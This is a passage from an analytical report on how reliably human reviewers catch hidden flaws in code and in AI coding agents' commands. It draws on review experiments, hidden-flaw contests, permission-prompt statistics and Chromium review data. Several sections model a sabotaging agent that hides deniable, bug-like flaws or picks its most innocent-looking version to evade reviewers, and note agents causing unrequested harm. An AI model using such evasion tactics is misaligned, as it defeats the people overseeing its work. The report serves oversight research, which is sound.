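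| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper's summary says that the instruction increased the probability of detection eight times. The eight is in fact an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. Of the 117 reviewers who received an instruction, with or without a checklist, 84 found at least one flaw and 33 found neither. Of the 33 who received none, 8 found at least one and 25 found neither. This gives

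$$\text{ratio of odds} = \frac{84/33}{8/25} \approx 8.0$$

$$\text{ratio of probabilities} = \frac{84/117}{8/33} = \frac{72\%}{24\%} \approx 3.0$$

Instructed reviewers were therefore three times as likely to find something. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare, and finding a flaw was not rare once reviewers had been told to look. The same correction applies to the 2021 paper. Reviewers in that study found the injection 65% of the time and the quantity flaw 21% of the time, so they were about three times as likely to find the injection. The claim that they were seven times more likely treats the odds ratio of 6.9 as a ratio of probabilities.

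A threefold rise from one added instruction is large, even though the uninstructed group was small. Its 8 out of 33 is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 41%, and even 41% is far below 72%. The rise was steeper for the leak to the log, from 3% to 46%, but the 3% is one person, so the exact size of that rise means little.

That one person worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. The line stood out because of those emails, which in effect gave the instruction that the researchers had withheld.

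The other uninstructed reviewers most often said they had missed the leak because they were concentrating on something else. One had been looking at structure and readability, but added that they would probably have missed the leak anyway. The instruction contained little more than a definition, so it cannot have taught anyone much about security and must mainly have changed what reviewers looked for.

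In the 2022 experiment, everyone reviewed the same code, and the instruction alone raised detection of the outdated method from 21% to 61%. This makes it more plausible that much of the gap between Anthropic's unwarned testers and the warned players of the scalex.dev game came from what people thought their task was. Code review is slower than answering a prompt, however, so the size of the effect may differ.

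Each participant in the experiment reviewed one change straight after reading the instruction, so nobody had to follow it for long. Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026) note in *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* that improvements from security prompts often fade quickly. A reminder at the top of every review could become as easy to ignore as the permission prompts.

### Why the checklists added so little

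The general checklist had 22 questions, which the researchers cut down from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The tailored one had seven, all relevant to the change. Both included questions that pointed to the two planted flaws, and two security engineers had confirmed beforehand which questions these were. The page warned people who left questions unanswered.

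Neither list produced a significant gain over the instruction alone. For the leak to the log, the detection rate was 46% in all three groups. For the outdated method, the tailored list seemed to help, with 68% against 61%. (The paper's table prints 61% for both groups, but 28 of 41 is 68%.) With about 40 people per group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 28. The experiment therefore shows that a checklist does not replace asking people to think about security, but it does not rule out that a checklist could usefully add to it.

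Some reviewers explained what had gone wrong. A few read the list of questions only after finishing their review, or ignored it. Others lacked the knowledge to answer the questions correctly. For example, one participant had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. A question can direct such a reviewer to the right line, but the reviewer will still approve it.

For others the list worked as intended. Some said it made them go back and check what the program was writing to the log. In all, 32 of the 76 people who had a list found it helpful, though ten of them said they could have found the flaws without it.

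A checklist for reviewing agents' commands would probably have the same limit. The question "Does this command send data outside the company?" helps only reviewers who can tell from the command where the data will go.

### Seniority and specific knowledge

The experiments give little support for the idea that senior developers are better reviewers. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application solely for security flaws. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds, including SQL injection. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

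In the same experiment, people who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. We would expect this if reviewers differ partly in how readily they raise an alarm, like Ann and Ben in the earlier example. A company that picked reviewers by the number of real flaws they found might end up with the most suspicious people.

In the two Zurich experiments, too, neither years of professional development nor years of Java programming predicted who found the flaws, once the researchers allowed for other factors. In the 2021 experiment, people who had reviewed code more often in the past year did better, but the 2022 experiment tested for the same effect and detected none for either flaw. Frequent reviewing may help, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for an explicit instruction.

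A more consistent predictor was whether people said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Those who said so were better at detecting the flaws in the 2021 study. In the 2022 study, they were more likely to find the leak to the log, but not clearly more likely to find the outdated method. Participants in 2022 answered the question after learning about the flaws, so those who had just done well may have described their habits more favourably.

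Researchers have also studied "blindspots", cases where a developer misunderstands or overlooks something about a library function (ready-made code that programmers can call). For example, a developer may write a program that checks a file and then uses it, overlooking that another program can change the file in between. In these experiments, developers read short code puzzles and work out what the code will do, without being told that the subject is security.

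Oliveira and colleagues ran an experiment with planted vulnerabilities in Java code in 2018. According to Ivory and colleagues, developers solved puzzles without a blindspot significantly more often than puzzles with one, and neither working memory nor speed of thought made a difference. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) reports that input and output functions were especially likely to cause trouble, and that experience did not help people notice the problem. *Worrisome Patterns in Developers* (2021) also reports that expertise and experience did not help, in a study of 109 developers that appears to be the same experiment.

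Brun and colleagues repeated the work in Python. *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development* (2022) reports that developers with better long-term recall solved more of the blindspot puzzles, while short-term memory, memory span and episodic memory had no effect. Ivory and colleagues describe the effect of long-term memory as small. The 2022 paper also suggests that people miss blindspots because they expect library functions to be secure by default.

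Ivory and colleagues gave eight of the Python puzzles to 37 freelance programmers hired in late 2023. Six puzzles contained a blindspot, and the odds of a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high on those six as on the other two. Some of this difference may be due to complexity, because the two ordinary puzzles each scored 2 on a standard measure of complexity, while the blindspot puzzles averaged 3.3.

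Neither programming experience nor knowledge of cybersecurity significantly affected how many puzzles people solved. A study of 37 people could easily miss a moderate effect, but the statistical tests suggested that there was no effect, rather than too little data to detect one, and the result agrees with the earlier studies.

Ivory and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether careful thinkers do better than intuitive ones. They gave the freelancers short problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as working out the price of a ball from the combined price of a bat and a ball. 78% of the freelancers got all three of the original problems right, compared with 17% of participants in the study that introduced the test. Some freelancers may have asked a chatbot, and Ivory and colleagues say this could make the scores worthless. Neither these scores nor those from a questionnaire about rational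 decision-making predicted success.

The paper nevertheless concludes that reflection and rational decision-making are linked to better performance. Much of the support comes from 740 simulated observations, which the researchers made by adding random variation to the answers of the same 37 people. Such a simulation helps to plan a larger study, but it adds no evidence beyond those 37 people's answers.

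These results seem to conflict with what reviewers say about themselves. In the Zurich experiments, people who missed a flaw often blamed a lack of knowledge, and those who recognised the outdated password method usually said they already knew it was broken. Both can be true if detection depends on knowing about the particular flaw. A programmer with twenty years of experience may never have heard of a weakness that a junior employee at a bank read about in an email last month. If so, a company choosing people to approve an agent's database commands would do better to pick those who have dealt with database accidents than those who are most senior.

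### Judging fixes that a machine wrote

Reviewers in the experiments described so far had no reason to think that a machine had written the code, but those in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) knew that one had. The participants, 72 master's students, saw several proposed fixes for each of seven real vulnerabilities. Automatic repair tools had generated the fixes, and experts had already classed each as correct, partially correct or wrong. The students classified the fixes themselves and chose one to adopt for each vulnerability.

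Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong fixes are easier to identify than correct ones. They report that students recognised 43% of wrong fixes as wrong and 24% of correct fixes as correct. The first figure does not match the counts in their table, which come to about 67%. By the same counts, the students also called about 56% of the correct fixes wrong, so they caught many wrong fixes mainly because they rejected most fixes of either kind. If a wrong fix is treated as the danger, the 67% catch rate and 56% false-alarm rate give a d′ of only about 0.3.

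The students did somewhat better when they had to choose between fixes. For four of the vulnerabilities, at least one fix was correct, and students adopted a correct one 51% of the time, compared with about 36% if they had picked at random. This task is closer to what a rater does when comparing two outputs, although the students had four or five options and most had no experience of finding vulnerabilities.

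The researchers then told the students that a tool specialised in security had produced some of the fixes. This was true for one group, but for the other, the labelled fixes came from an ordinary tool. Students in both groups switched towards the fixes with the security label, whether or not those fixes were good. In the group told the truth, 17 of the switches were from a correct fix to a wrong one. The security tool had produced a correct fix for only one of the seven vulnerabilities, so even an accurate label was misleading.

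Reviewers may therefore examine code more closely when told to think about security, but trust it more when told that a security tool has already dealt with security. The repair tools were cruder than today's coding agents, and professionals might be less influenced by the label than the students were. But an agent can easily describe its own change as a security fix, and reviewers should not treat that description as evidence.

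### Why reviewers neglect security

Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 people who review code. They first asked survey respondents what kinds of issue they focused on, without mentioning security. Only 9 of the 182 named security, fewer than half the number who named performance. After the researchers raised the subject, 111 said they always considered security when reviewing.

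Some of the 111 may not have thought to mention security at first. But if 61% of reviewers always considered it, the uninstructed group in the 2022 experiment should have done much better. The second answer probably reflects what people think a good reviewer ought to do. Companies that ask their staff whether they check for dangerous code are likely to get the same kind of answer.

The interviews suggest why a conscientious developer can skip the check. Seven of the ten developers interviewed assumed security was the job of another team or part of the system. One front-end developer thought security mattered more for those who handle the data. Another developer, who had a background in security, assumed some other part of the system had already dealt with it. Two said there was little to worry about because their code was for internal use.

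Each of these assumptions is reasonable for one person, but if everyone makes the same one, nobody checks. Only 21 of the 182 survey respondents said that security experts reviewed their changes. With coding agents, a developer who knows that a classifier screens the agent's commands can also assume that it will catch the dangerous ones.

Most respondents said that their company or project expected developers to ensure security during review, but only 38% said it provided training and 24% that its leaders gave credit for secure reviews. Braz and Bacchelli also asked what made the task hard. The most common answer, with 44 mentions, was a lack of knowledge and training. Others pointed out that a review shows only part of an application, and that some vulnerabilities lie in outside libraries or in the way separate parts interact.

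If reviewers neglect security mostly because they think it is someone else's job, making it explicitly theirs should help more than choosing senior people or handing out a longer checklist. The 2022 experiment is consistent with that. Assigning responsibility would do less for the 45 people who could not find the unchecked quantity even after learning that the code was vulnerable. They knew in general terms what to look for, but needed to imagine how someone would misuse that particular feature. Braz and colleagues propose teaching security through concrete attacks, because people seem to remember those better than general rules. Their experiments did not test such training, and reviewers who learn to recognise more attacks may still miss a new one that looks like ordinary arithmetic.

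## Exercises and contests with deliberately hidden flaws

Braz and colleagues modelled their planted flaws on honest mistakes. Reviewers seem to be better at finding deliberately hidden flaws when they already know the surrounding code. In one university exercise, pairs of students found about 80% of the changes that classmates had hidden in a short, familiar program. In another course, where students hid flaws in programs they had written themselves, reviewers missed many of them.

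### A rigged version of a familiar program

Much of this work began with electronic voting, because voters who use a machine that keeps no paper record have to trust its code. In Hack-a-Vote, an exercise at Rice University from the early 2000s, graduate students started with a working voting program of about 2,000 lines, which checked a voter's PIN, displayed the races, recorded the choices and tallied the votes.

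Working in pairs, the students spent two weeks playing corrupt developers paid to rig an election without getting caught. Each pair then had one week to audit the versions made by two other pairs. The rules forbade comparing a version with the original program, which would have revealed every change at once. The Rice Thresher (2008) reported that the course was still running the exercise that year, again with two groups auditing each program.

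Some of the hidden changes altered the votes or the tally, some let people vote without a valid PIN or more than once, some exposed how individuals had voted, and some disabled the machines. Several had no effect under the conditions a tester was likely to create, so running the program a few times would not have revealed them.

At least one of the two pairs found every hidden change except one, and both pairs found about two in three. These figures give a rough catch rate for a single pair. A change that both pairs found counts in full, and a change that only one of them found counts as half:

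$$\text{catch rate of one pair} \approx \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (\text{slightly under } \tfrac{1}{3}) \approx 80\%$$

If each pair independently missed 20% of the changes, both would miss a given change about 4% of the time. Only one change escaped everyone, which fits that estimate. It was an extra start-up option that could cut a voting terminal off from the central console. Only about a dozen students took part, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a second, separate audit helped a lot. Anthropic's testers added much less to what its classifier caught, because they did worst on the commands it missed.

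The auditors had several advantages. They had just spent two weeks working on the same program, so they could partly compare versions from memory. The code was short, clean and well commented, and the rules prohibited rewriting large parts of it. They also knew that every version contained at least one hidden flaw. But they were students with other work to do, and they had only a week for two audits.

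The ban on comparing versions makes the exercise harder than much human review of coding agents' work, because someone reviewing an agent's edits can usually see which lines changed. That helps only when there is an honest earlier version to compare against, and there is none when an agent writes a new program.

Real systems are also much longer. The voting code of Diebold, a commercial manufacturer, had more than 50,000 lines. An employee of a firm that had reviewed it said that malicious code hidden in a program of that size would have a 99.9% chance of going undetected. That figure is a guess, though by someone with relevant experience. The Hack-a-Vote results don't disprove it, because nobody can remember 50,000 lines well enough to notice what has changed.

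### When the saboteurs write the whole program

Technology Liberation Front's *Hiding Bad Code Is Easy, Finding It Is Hard* (2006) quotes the computer scientist Avi Rubin on a security course he taught in 2004. In the first third of the term, each group of students built a simple voting machine. In the second, they planted a back door, a way to change the votes and the audit log without detection. They handed in one version with the back door and one without. In the last third, they examined other groups' machines.

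Each group received one honest machine, one rigged machine and a third that Rubin chose at random, without being told which was which. Because some machines were honest, students could not succeed by calling every machine rigged, as an auditor in Hack-a-Vote could safely have done. Rubin's account reports only that many groups hid code that went undetected and that some groups did find malicious code. It does not give the counts needed to calculate a catch rate, a false-alarm rate or d′.

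One of those finds was nearly accidental. The auditing group used a different compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program the machine can run), and the incompatibility exposed the cheating. A reviewer who only read the code might have approved it.

Rubin concluded that hiding malicious code is much easier than finding it. The Rice results fit this conclusion less well, since two pairs of part-time auditors between them found nearly everything. The most plausible explanation is that Rubin's students controlled the whole program and could arrange innocent code around the back door, while their auditors had never seen a version without it. But his students also had longer to hide their work, and without counts it is hard to say how different the two sets of results were.

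Rubin thought the setting was artificial in ways that made auditing both easier and harder than it would be in practice. His auditors had just spent more than a month hiding code of their own, so they had a good idea of what others might try. Professional auditors would have more time, but a real manufacturer's code would be orders of magnitude longer, and an insider could work on it for years.

If flaws are harder to spot when the person hiding them also controls the surrounding code, a small edit to a project the reviewer knows well should be safer to approve than a complete program from the same agent. To test this directly, the same people could hide the same kinds of flaw in small edits and in complete programs.

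### Noticing a flaw without understanding it

Some of the Rice auditors spotted a hidden change but misjudged what it did. One such change could remove a candidate from the final tally and give that candidate's votes to someone else. A bug in the change may have made it harder to analyse. An auditor who sees only that the code is odd may report it as merely untidy, and election officials may then postpone fixing it until after the vote.

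Similarly, some of Braz and colleagues' reviewers noticed the database flaw but weren't sure that it was a problem. Even when experts know that a program is malicious, they can struggle to see what it does. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that misbehaves. The judges received more than 100 entries in 2008 and did not find it easy to work out what each one secretly did (Underhanded C Contest, 2008).

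How well a reviewer needs to understand a command or a line of code depends on the decision. Someone at a permission prompt can refuse a command on a vague suspicion, and the worst result is a short delay. A code reviewer usually has to explain an objection to the author. If the author is an agent, it can reply within seconds with a plausible reason for the odd line, and a reviewer who never understood the line can't respond well.

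This also makes catch rates hard to compare. One study could count a flaw as caught when the reviewer points to the right line, another only when the reviewer explains what will go wrong, and a third only when the reviewer realises that the flaw is deliberate. Hack-a-Vote's auditors would score lower by the second and third standards than by the first.

### What it means when experts find nothing

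In 2007, security experts spent about 90 hours in total reviewing Pvote, a voting program of only 460 lines that Ka-Ping Yee had written to be as easy to verify as possible. They found no bugs. The code might have had none, or the reviewers might have missed some, so the review's organisers then inserted flaws deliberately to learn how far that result could be trusted.

Suppose that *p* is the chance, before the review, that the program contains a serious flaw, and *m* is the reviewers' miss rate. If reviewers never report a flaw that isn't there, the chance that the program is still flawed after a clean review is

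$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1 - p)}$$

For a program that had an even chance of being flawed, this gives:

| Reviewers' catch rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean review |
|---|---|
| 14% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

A clean review would remove most of the doubt about a program if the reviewers caught flaws at the Rice students' rate, but would hardly change anyone's opinion if they caught them at the rate of Anthropic's testers. The review looks the same in either case, so the only way to know the reviewers' catch rate is to measure how often they find flaws that someone knows are there.

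David Wagner, who ran the study with Yee, later published a reconstruction of the altered program so that other programmers could try it. He described the original review's conditions in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). The organisers told the experts that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one bug. They had chosen a bug that would not show up in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. Wagner doesn't say there whether the experts found it.

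The experts also had help that few reviewers get. They had an explanation of the program's design and a detailed written argument that it was secure. They could question the organisers, but were to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, the organisers promised to answer truthfully any question whose answer the reviewers could in principle check mechanically, such as how a feature of the programming language works.

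That rule would suit people who review an agent's code. They can usefully ask the agent which other files call a function, because they can confirm the answer with a search, but they are supposed to judge for themselves whether the change is safe.

Failure in such a test is more informative than success, because the experts knew that a bug existed and roughly where it was, and they had been told neither when they reviewed the original program. If they miss the flaw even then, their failure to report one in the original program is weak evidence that it had none. If they find it, they might still have missed it without the warning, just as some of Braz and colleagues' reviewers found a flaw only after a warning.

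The number of inserted flaws matters too. A reviewer who finds the only one might have a catch rate as low as 5%, because a reviewer with that rate would still find it one time in 20. By the same standard, a reviewer who finds ten out of ten must have a catch rate of at least 74%. Asking more people to look for a single flaw does not solve this, because it shows how easy that flaw is to find but little about how easy others are.

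A company could use the same method on the people who review its agents' code. It would insert known flaws into some of the changes without telling the reviewers which ones, then remove any flaws they missed before release. The measured detection rate would be too high if the inserted flaws were cruder than those an agent might produce.

### Contests for innocent-looking code

Scott Craver, a professor at Binghamton University, started the Underhanded C Contest, named after the C programming language, in 2005. According to the contest's *FAQ*, he was inspired by an earlier contest in which programmers wrote a vote counter that miscounts on election day. He was impressed that even a very short program could pass every test beforehand and then go wrong on one specific day.

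Each year's task is a simple piece of data processing with a secret fault:

| Year | What the program appears to do | What it secretly does |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Blocks out parts of an image | Leaves traces of the hidden parts |
| 2009 | Sorts airline baggage records | Lets a staff member's comment tamper with a record |
| 2013 | Measures how closely two users of a social network are connected | Gives the attacker a close friend's access to strangers |
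| 2014 | Archives posts that match a secret government request | Reveals who is under surveillance |
| 2015 | Detects fissile material for a disarmament treaty | Lets a country fake the result |

The main goal of the Underhanded C Contest is to write code that "easily passes visual inspection by other programmers" (Craver, 2014, *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open*). Entries earn more points for being short and readable, for flaws that still look innocent with syntax highlighting, and for flaws that are likely to go unnoticed for a long time. A trick that depends on misreading a character is worth as much as one that depends on an obscure technical rule. The 2009 winner's program misbehaved because of a missing comma (Craver, 2013, *The 6th Underhanded C Contest is now Open*).

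The winning programs are short. The 2008 winner had 55 lines and the 2013 winner had 54. Underhanded C Contest's *The 2013 Challenge* (2013) notes that solving the problem in so few lines would have been hard even without hiding a flaw. All three winners from 2008 to 2013 would easily fit in a change that a coding agent produces in a few minutes.

Entrants in the Underhanded Solidity Contest hide flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital assets on a blockchain, written in the Solidity language. The 2022 task was to build an exchange that looks fair but can be manipulated, and 18 of the 19 entries were eligible (Solidity, 2022). The 2020 contest had 16 qualifying entries, according to *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020).

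Both contests reward brevity because flaws are easier to hide in long or messy code, and the Solidity rules state this explicitly (Solidity, 2020). Entrants therefore give up one of the best ways a real saboteur has to hide a flaw. A flaw that gets past readers in 54 clean lines would probably get past more of them in a thousand-line change.

### Why a winning flaw should look like a mistake

Craver awards extra points for flaws that could pass for honest programming errors when found. The rules made this criterion especially important in the 2014 task, because a programmer who deliberately revealed the surveillance would have been in serious trouble. Craver praised one 2009 runner-up's slightly clumsy code for making the flaw look like a beginner's mistake.

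A deniable flaw lets the saboteur survive being caught. Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of an agent's sabotage attempts. If every catch is obviously deliberate and leads the company to stop using the agent, the agent has a 20% chance of ever getting a flaw through, because it must succeed the first time. If every catch looks like an ordinary bug, the reviewers fix it and the agent carries on. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

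$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

The reviewers' catch rate is 80% in both cases, but they protect the project far better when they can recognise intent. Often they can't, but they can still count the errors from each agent. Ten innocent-looking errors from one agent that all weaken the same safeguard are more suspicious together than any one of them alone.

Such a pattern would be easiest to see if the same person reviewed all of an agent's work, or if reviewers kept a shared record of the flaws they fixed, because nobody sees more than one mistake when a different colleague corrects each one without reporting it.

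### Why the contests give no catch rate

A good entry will emerge from a large enough field even if reviewers are excellent. Imagine judges who catch 99% of hidden flaws. In a contest with 100 entries, the chance that at least one flaw escapes them is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If reviewers catch 95% of hidden flaws, the chance rises above 99%. We would therefore expect a brilliant winning entry whether reviewers miss half of all hidden flaws or one in 20.

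The losing entries show that many deliberate flaws are easy to see. Craver called one 2013 program too visible because anyone who noticed a strange line in it would see that the line was intentional. He also said the flaw in a 2009 runner-up was easy to spot. According to Solidity (2020), the judges of the 2020 Solidity contest thought one entry had a great idea behind it but found its code suspicious.

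Some of the best entrants have also succeeded more than once. Linus Åkesson came third in 2008, earned a mention in 2013 and won in 2015, as he recounts in *Faking Fissile Material*. John Meacham, the 2008 winner, also won a prize in a similar contest for encryption software, which Caudill (2015) describes in *On the Underhanded Crypto Contest*. If hiding flaws well is a rare skill, the winning programs are a poor guide to what an ordinary malicious programmer could do. They may better indicate what a capable agent could do by writing many versions and submitting only the most innocent-looking one, since the contest also selects the best of many entries.

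Many entries rely on the same tricks. According to the Underhanded C Contest, about a third of the 2015 submissions used one trick, involving a special value that means "not a number". The most common 2008 entries also used one of two approaches. A reviewer who studied past contests would recognise many of these flaws, and both contests publish entries partly for that reason, but a saboteur can also read them and avoid the familiar tricks.

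Contests based on visual inspection also leave out some of the reviewer's tools. One 2013 runner-up depended on a mistake that the compiler warns about, so a team that read the warnings would have had a good chance of catching it. By contrast, the Pvote bug and some of the Hack-a-Vote changes were designed to survive testing. Reading code and running it catch different flaws, so an estimate based on only one of these methods can be too high or too low.

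Craver thinks his contest shows the need for more code review, and he objects to the idea that it discredits the practice. His reading is reasonable, since a second reader may catch a flaw that the first missed, as happened at Rice. But the contest does not measure how much an additional reader would help.

The contest organisers could easily have estimated how often experts catch flaws hidden by determined opponents. The Underhanded C Contest (2015) had entrants explain their flaw in a separate file, so that the judges could first assess the program without knowing the trick. Solidity (2024) also asked for a separate spoiler file. If each judge had written down the suspected flaw before opening that file, the contests would have produced a catch rate. Including some programs with no hidden flaw would have added a false-alarm rate. Rubin's course could also have supplied a false-alarm rate,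 but Hack-a-Vote could not, because every program in it had a flaw.

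## Records from real use

Nobody plants dangerous commands among those that Claude Code users review at work, so nobody knows how many are dangerous. Users approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate for permission prompts of 93% when it introduced auto mode and 97% in August 2026.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex. By contrast, it points out, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for a task. This shows that users are capable of refusing an agent.

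But users have good reason to reject plans much more often than commands. They may prefer a different design or have forgotten to mention a requirement, and rejecting the plan is an ordinary way to steer the agent. Few people have a reason to object to `npm test`. If almost every command were safe, even a perfectly attentive user would approve almost all of them. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, so it approves routine work even more readily than users do. A high approval rate is therefore not enough to show that a reviewer is careless.

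The refusal rate does limit how many dangerous commands users can be catching. If *p* is the prevalence of dangerous commands, then

$$\text{refusal rate} = p \times \text{catch rate} + (1-p) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

and therefore

$$\text{catch rate} \le \frac{\text{refusal rate}}{p}$$

If one command in ten were dangerous, users who refuse 3% of prompts could be catching at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, they could be catching anywhere from none to all of them. The 97% approval rate is therefore evidence of carelessness only to someone who already believes that well over 3% of prompts should be refused.

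Anthropic doesn't explain why refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, agents may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing, or the most critical users may have stopped relying on prompts.

People's settings are better evidence that they don't want to review commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command at all. Another 43% allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off.

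The approval rate excludes sessions without prompts, but dangerous commands in those sessions still run. Yan's participants caught 60% of dangerous commands when they saw a prompt. If people did the same in real use, a quarter of sessions had no prompts, and dangerous commands were equally common in sessions with and without prompts, people would catch 45% of dangerous commands overall. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, they would catch about 10%.

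Some people who switch off prompts may be working on an isolated machine, where a bad command can do little damage. Anthropic doesn't report how many. Training the rest to read shell commands would achieve little, because they have switched off the prompts that would show them the commands.

### Harm in sessions with manual approval

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred with manual approval and with auto mode. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review in May and June 2026, kept those from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data, and had a model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10.

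The first scale measured the severity of any harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

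This result agrees with the experiment on paid testers, and it comes from real work. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions its pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe.

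The pipeline might well flag auto mode sessions more often, because the agent works longer without stopping and so does more that could look suspicious. But longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do harm. If the pipeline flagged both modes equally often, auto mode's advantage per action would be larger than it appears from the percentages.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes production changes personally, and those who follow this advice will use manual approval where a mistake is most likely to score 7 or more. Manual sessions could then contain more serious harm even if people reviewed commands better than the classifier did. This explains the gap at lower severities less well, but users who adopted auto mode early may have differed in other ways, such as which model they used.

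A person did not necessarily approve every harmful action in a manual session at a prompt, because many users had rules that let broad classes of commands run automatically. Anthropic does not report how many of the harmful actions ran under such a rule. The grading model could also make mistakes, which would distort the comparison mainly if they differed between the two modes, for example because the model could detect which mode a session had used.

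The comparison therefore gives only modest support to the claim that auto mode is safer. It does show that agents caused serious unrequested harm even when users had kept manual approval on. But we can't tell from it how often users prevented such harm by refusing a dangerous command, because those sessions would count as harmless.

### What reviewers caught and missed in Chromium

Open-source software projects publish fuller records than Anthropic has. Reviewers' comments remain public, and when someone finds a vulnerability, researchers can often trace it back to the review where reviewers approved the code.

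di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016), in *A security perspective on code review*, studied Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. They read 1,155 randomly chosen comments that reviewers had written in 2014, and only 11 of them, or about 1%, concerned a security flaw. As with refusals at a permission prompt, the low share may reflect neglect or may simply mean that most changes had no such flaw.

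To collect more examples, di Biase and colleagues searched the comments for security-related words and found 71 flaws that reviewers had caught. They then started from vulnerabilities published in 2015 and identified 114 flaws that reviewers had missed. (The paper's abstract swaps these two numbers.) In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) used a similar method on more than 400,000 reviews from Chromium OS, a related operating system. They compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security flaw with 374 in which they missed one.

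The catch rates implied by these counts, 38% for the browser and 58% for the operating system, mean little because the researchers collected the catches and the misses in different ways. They counted a catch only if the reviewer's comment contained one of the chosen search words, and a miss only if someone later discovered the flaw and the researchers could find the original review. Paul and colleagues began with 591 fixed security bugs but could use only 239 of them, some of which came from several changes. Even with no change in the reviewers, a longer list of search words would have raised the apparent catch rate, and better bug records would have lowered it.

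The differences between kinds of flaw are more informative. These are some of the largest in the Chromium OS data:

| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Missing or faulty checks on input | 9 | 72 |
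| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after the program has released it | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws they can recognise from a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding more of the program. The search method somewhat exaggerates this pattern. The search words included the names of several dangerous functions, "race" and "leak", which reviewers would naturally use for some of the flaws in the top half of the table. A reviewer who caught an unchecked input by asking "what if this is negative?" would have used none of the search words.

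The search method probably does not explain the whole difference, though. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, the researchers knew exactly which flaws were in the code each reviewer read, and most reviewers also missed an unchecked quantity.

The browser study found a similar weakness. Reviewers caught 8 flaws and missed 33 in a group of C++ mistakes that includes using memory after the program has released it. This surprised di Biase and colleagues, who thought a reviewer could check for such mistakes by looking at the changed lines and a little code around them. Paul and colleagues' explanation seems better. The line that uses the memory can look correct, and the line that released it may be in another file.

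Paul and colleagues also looked at what predicted whether a review caught the flaw. Reviewers were less likely to catch it when the change touched more folders. They were more likely to catch it when they had done a larger share of the file's earlier reviews, which fits the success of the Rice students who audited a program they knew well. However, people who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss the flaw. They may have been working faster, or colleagues may have sent them the hardest changes.

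Reviewers caught more flaws in longer reviews, but this doesn't show that extra time helps them find flaws. Finding a flaw makes a review longer, because the author has to fix it before anyone can approve the change.

The two studies disagree about whether having more reviewers helps catch flaws. Of the 71 catches in the browser study, 39 came from reviews with more than two reviewers, and di Biase and colleagues suggest that larger groups find more. However, they don't report how many of the missed flaws passed through larger groups. Paul and colleagues compared catches with misses and found that the number of reviewers made no significant difference.

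### Noticing a problem and acting on it

In the code-review experiments, a reviewer succeeded by writing a comment that identified the flaw, but in a real project someone also has to fix the flaw.

*Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened after reviewers raised a concern in two projects: OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the programming language PHP. In random samples of 400 comments from each project, 84 OpenSSL comments and 67 PHP comments concerned a coding weakness, meaning a fault that can lead to a vulnerability, such as a failure to check the length of a message. Only 4 OpenSSL comments and 2 PHP comments explicitly mentioned a vulnerability. The 1% found in Chromium may therefore understate how much reviewers do for security.

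From about 135,000 comments, Charoenwet and colleagues identified 188 security concerns in OpenSSL and 123 in PHP. They could follow all but two of them:

| What happened next | OpenSSL | PHP |
|---|---|---|
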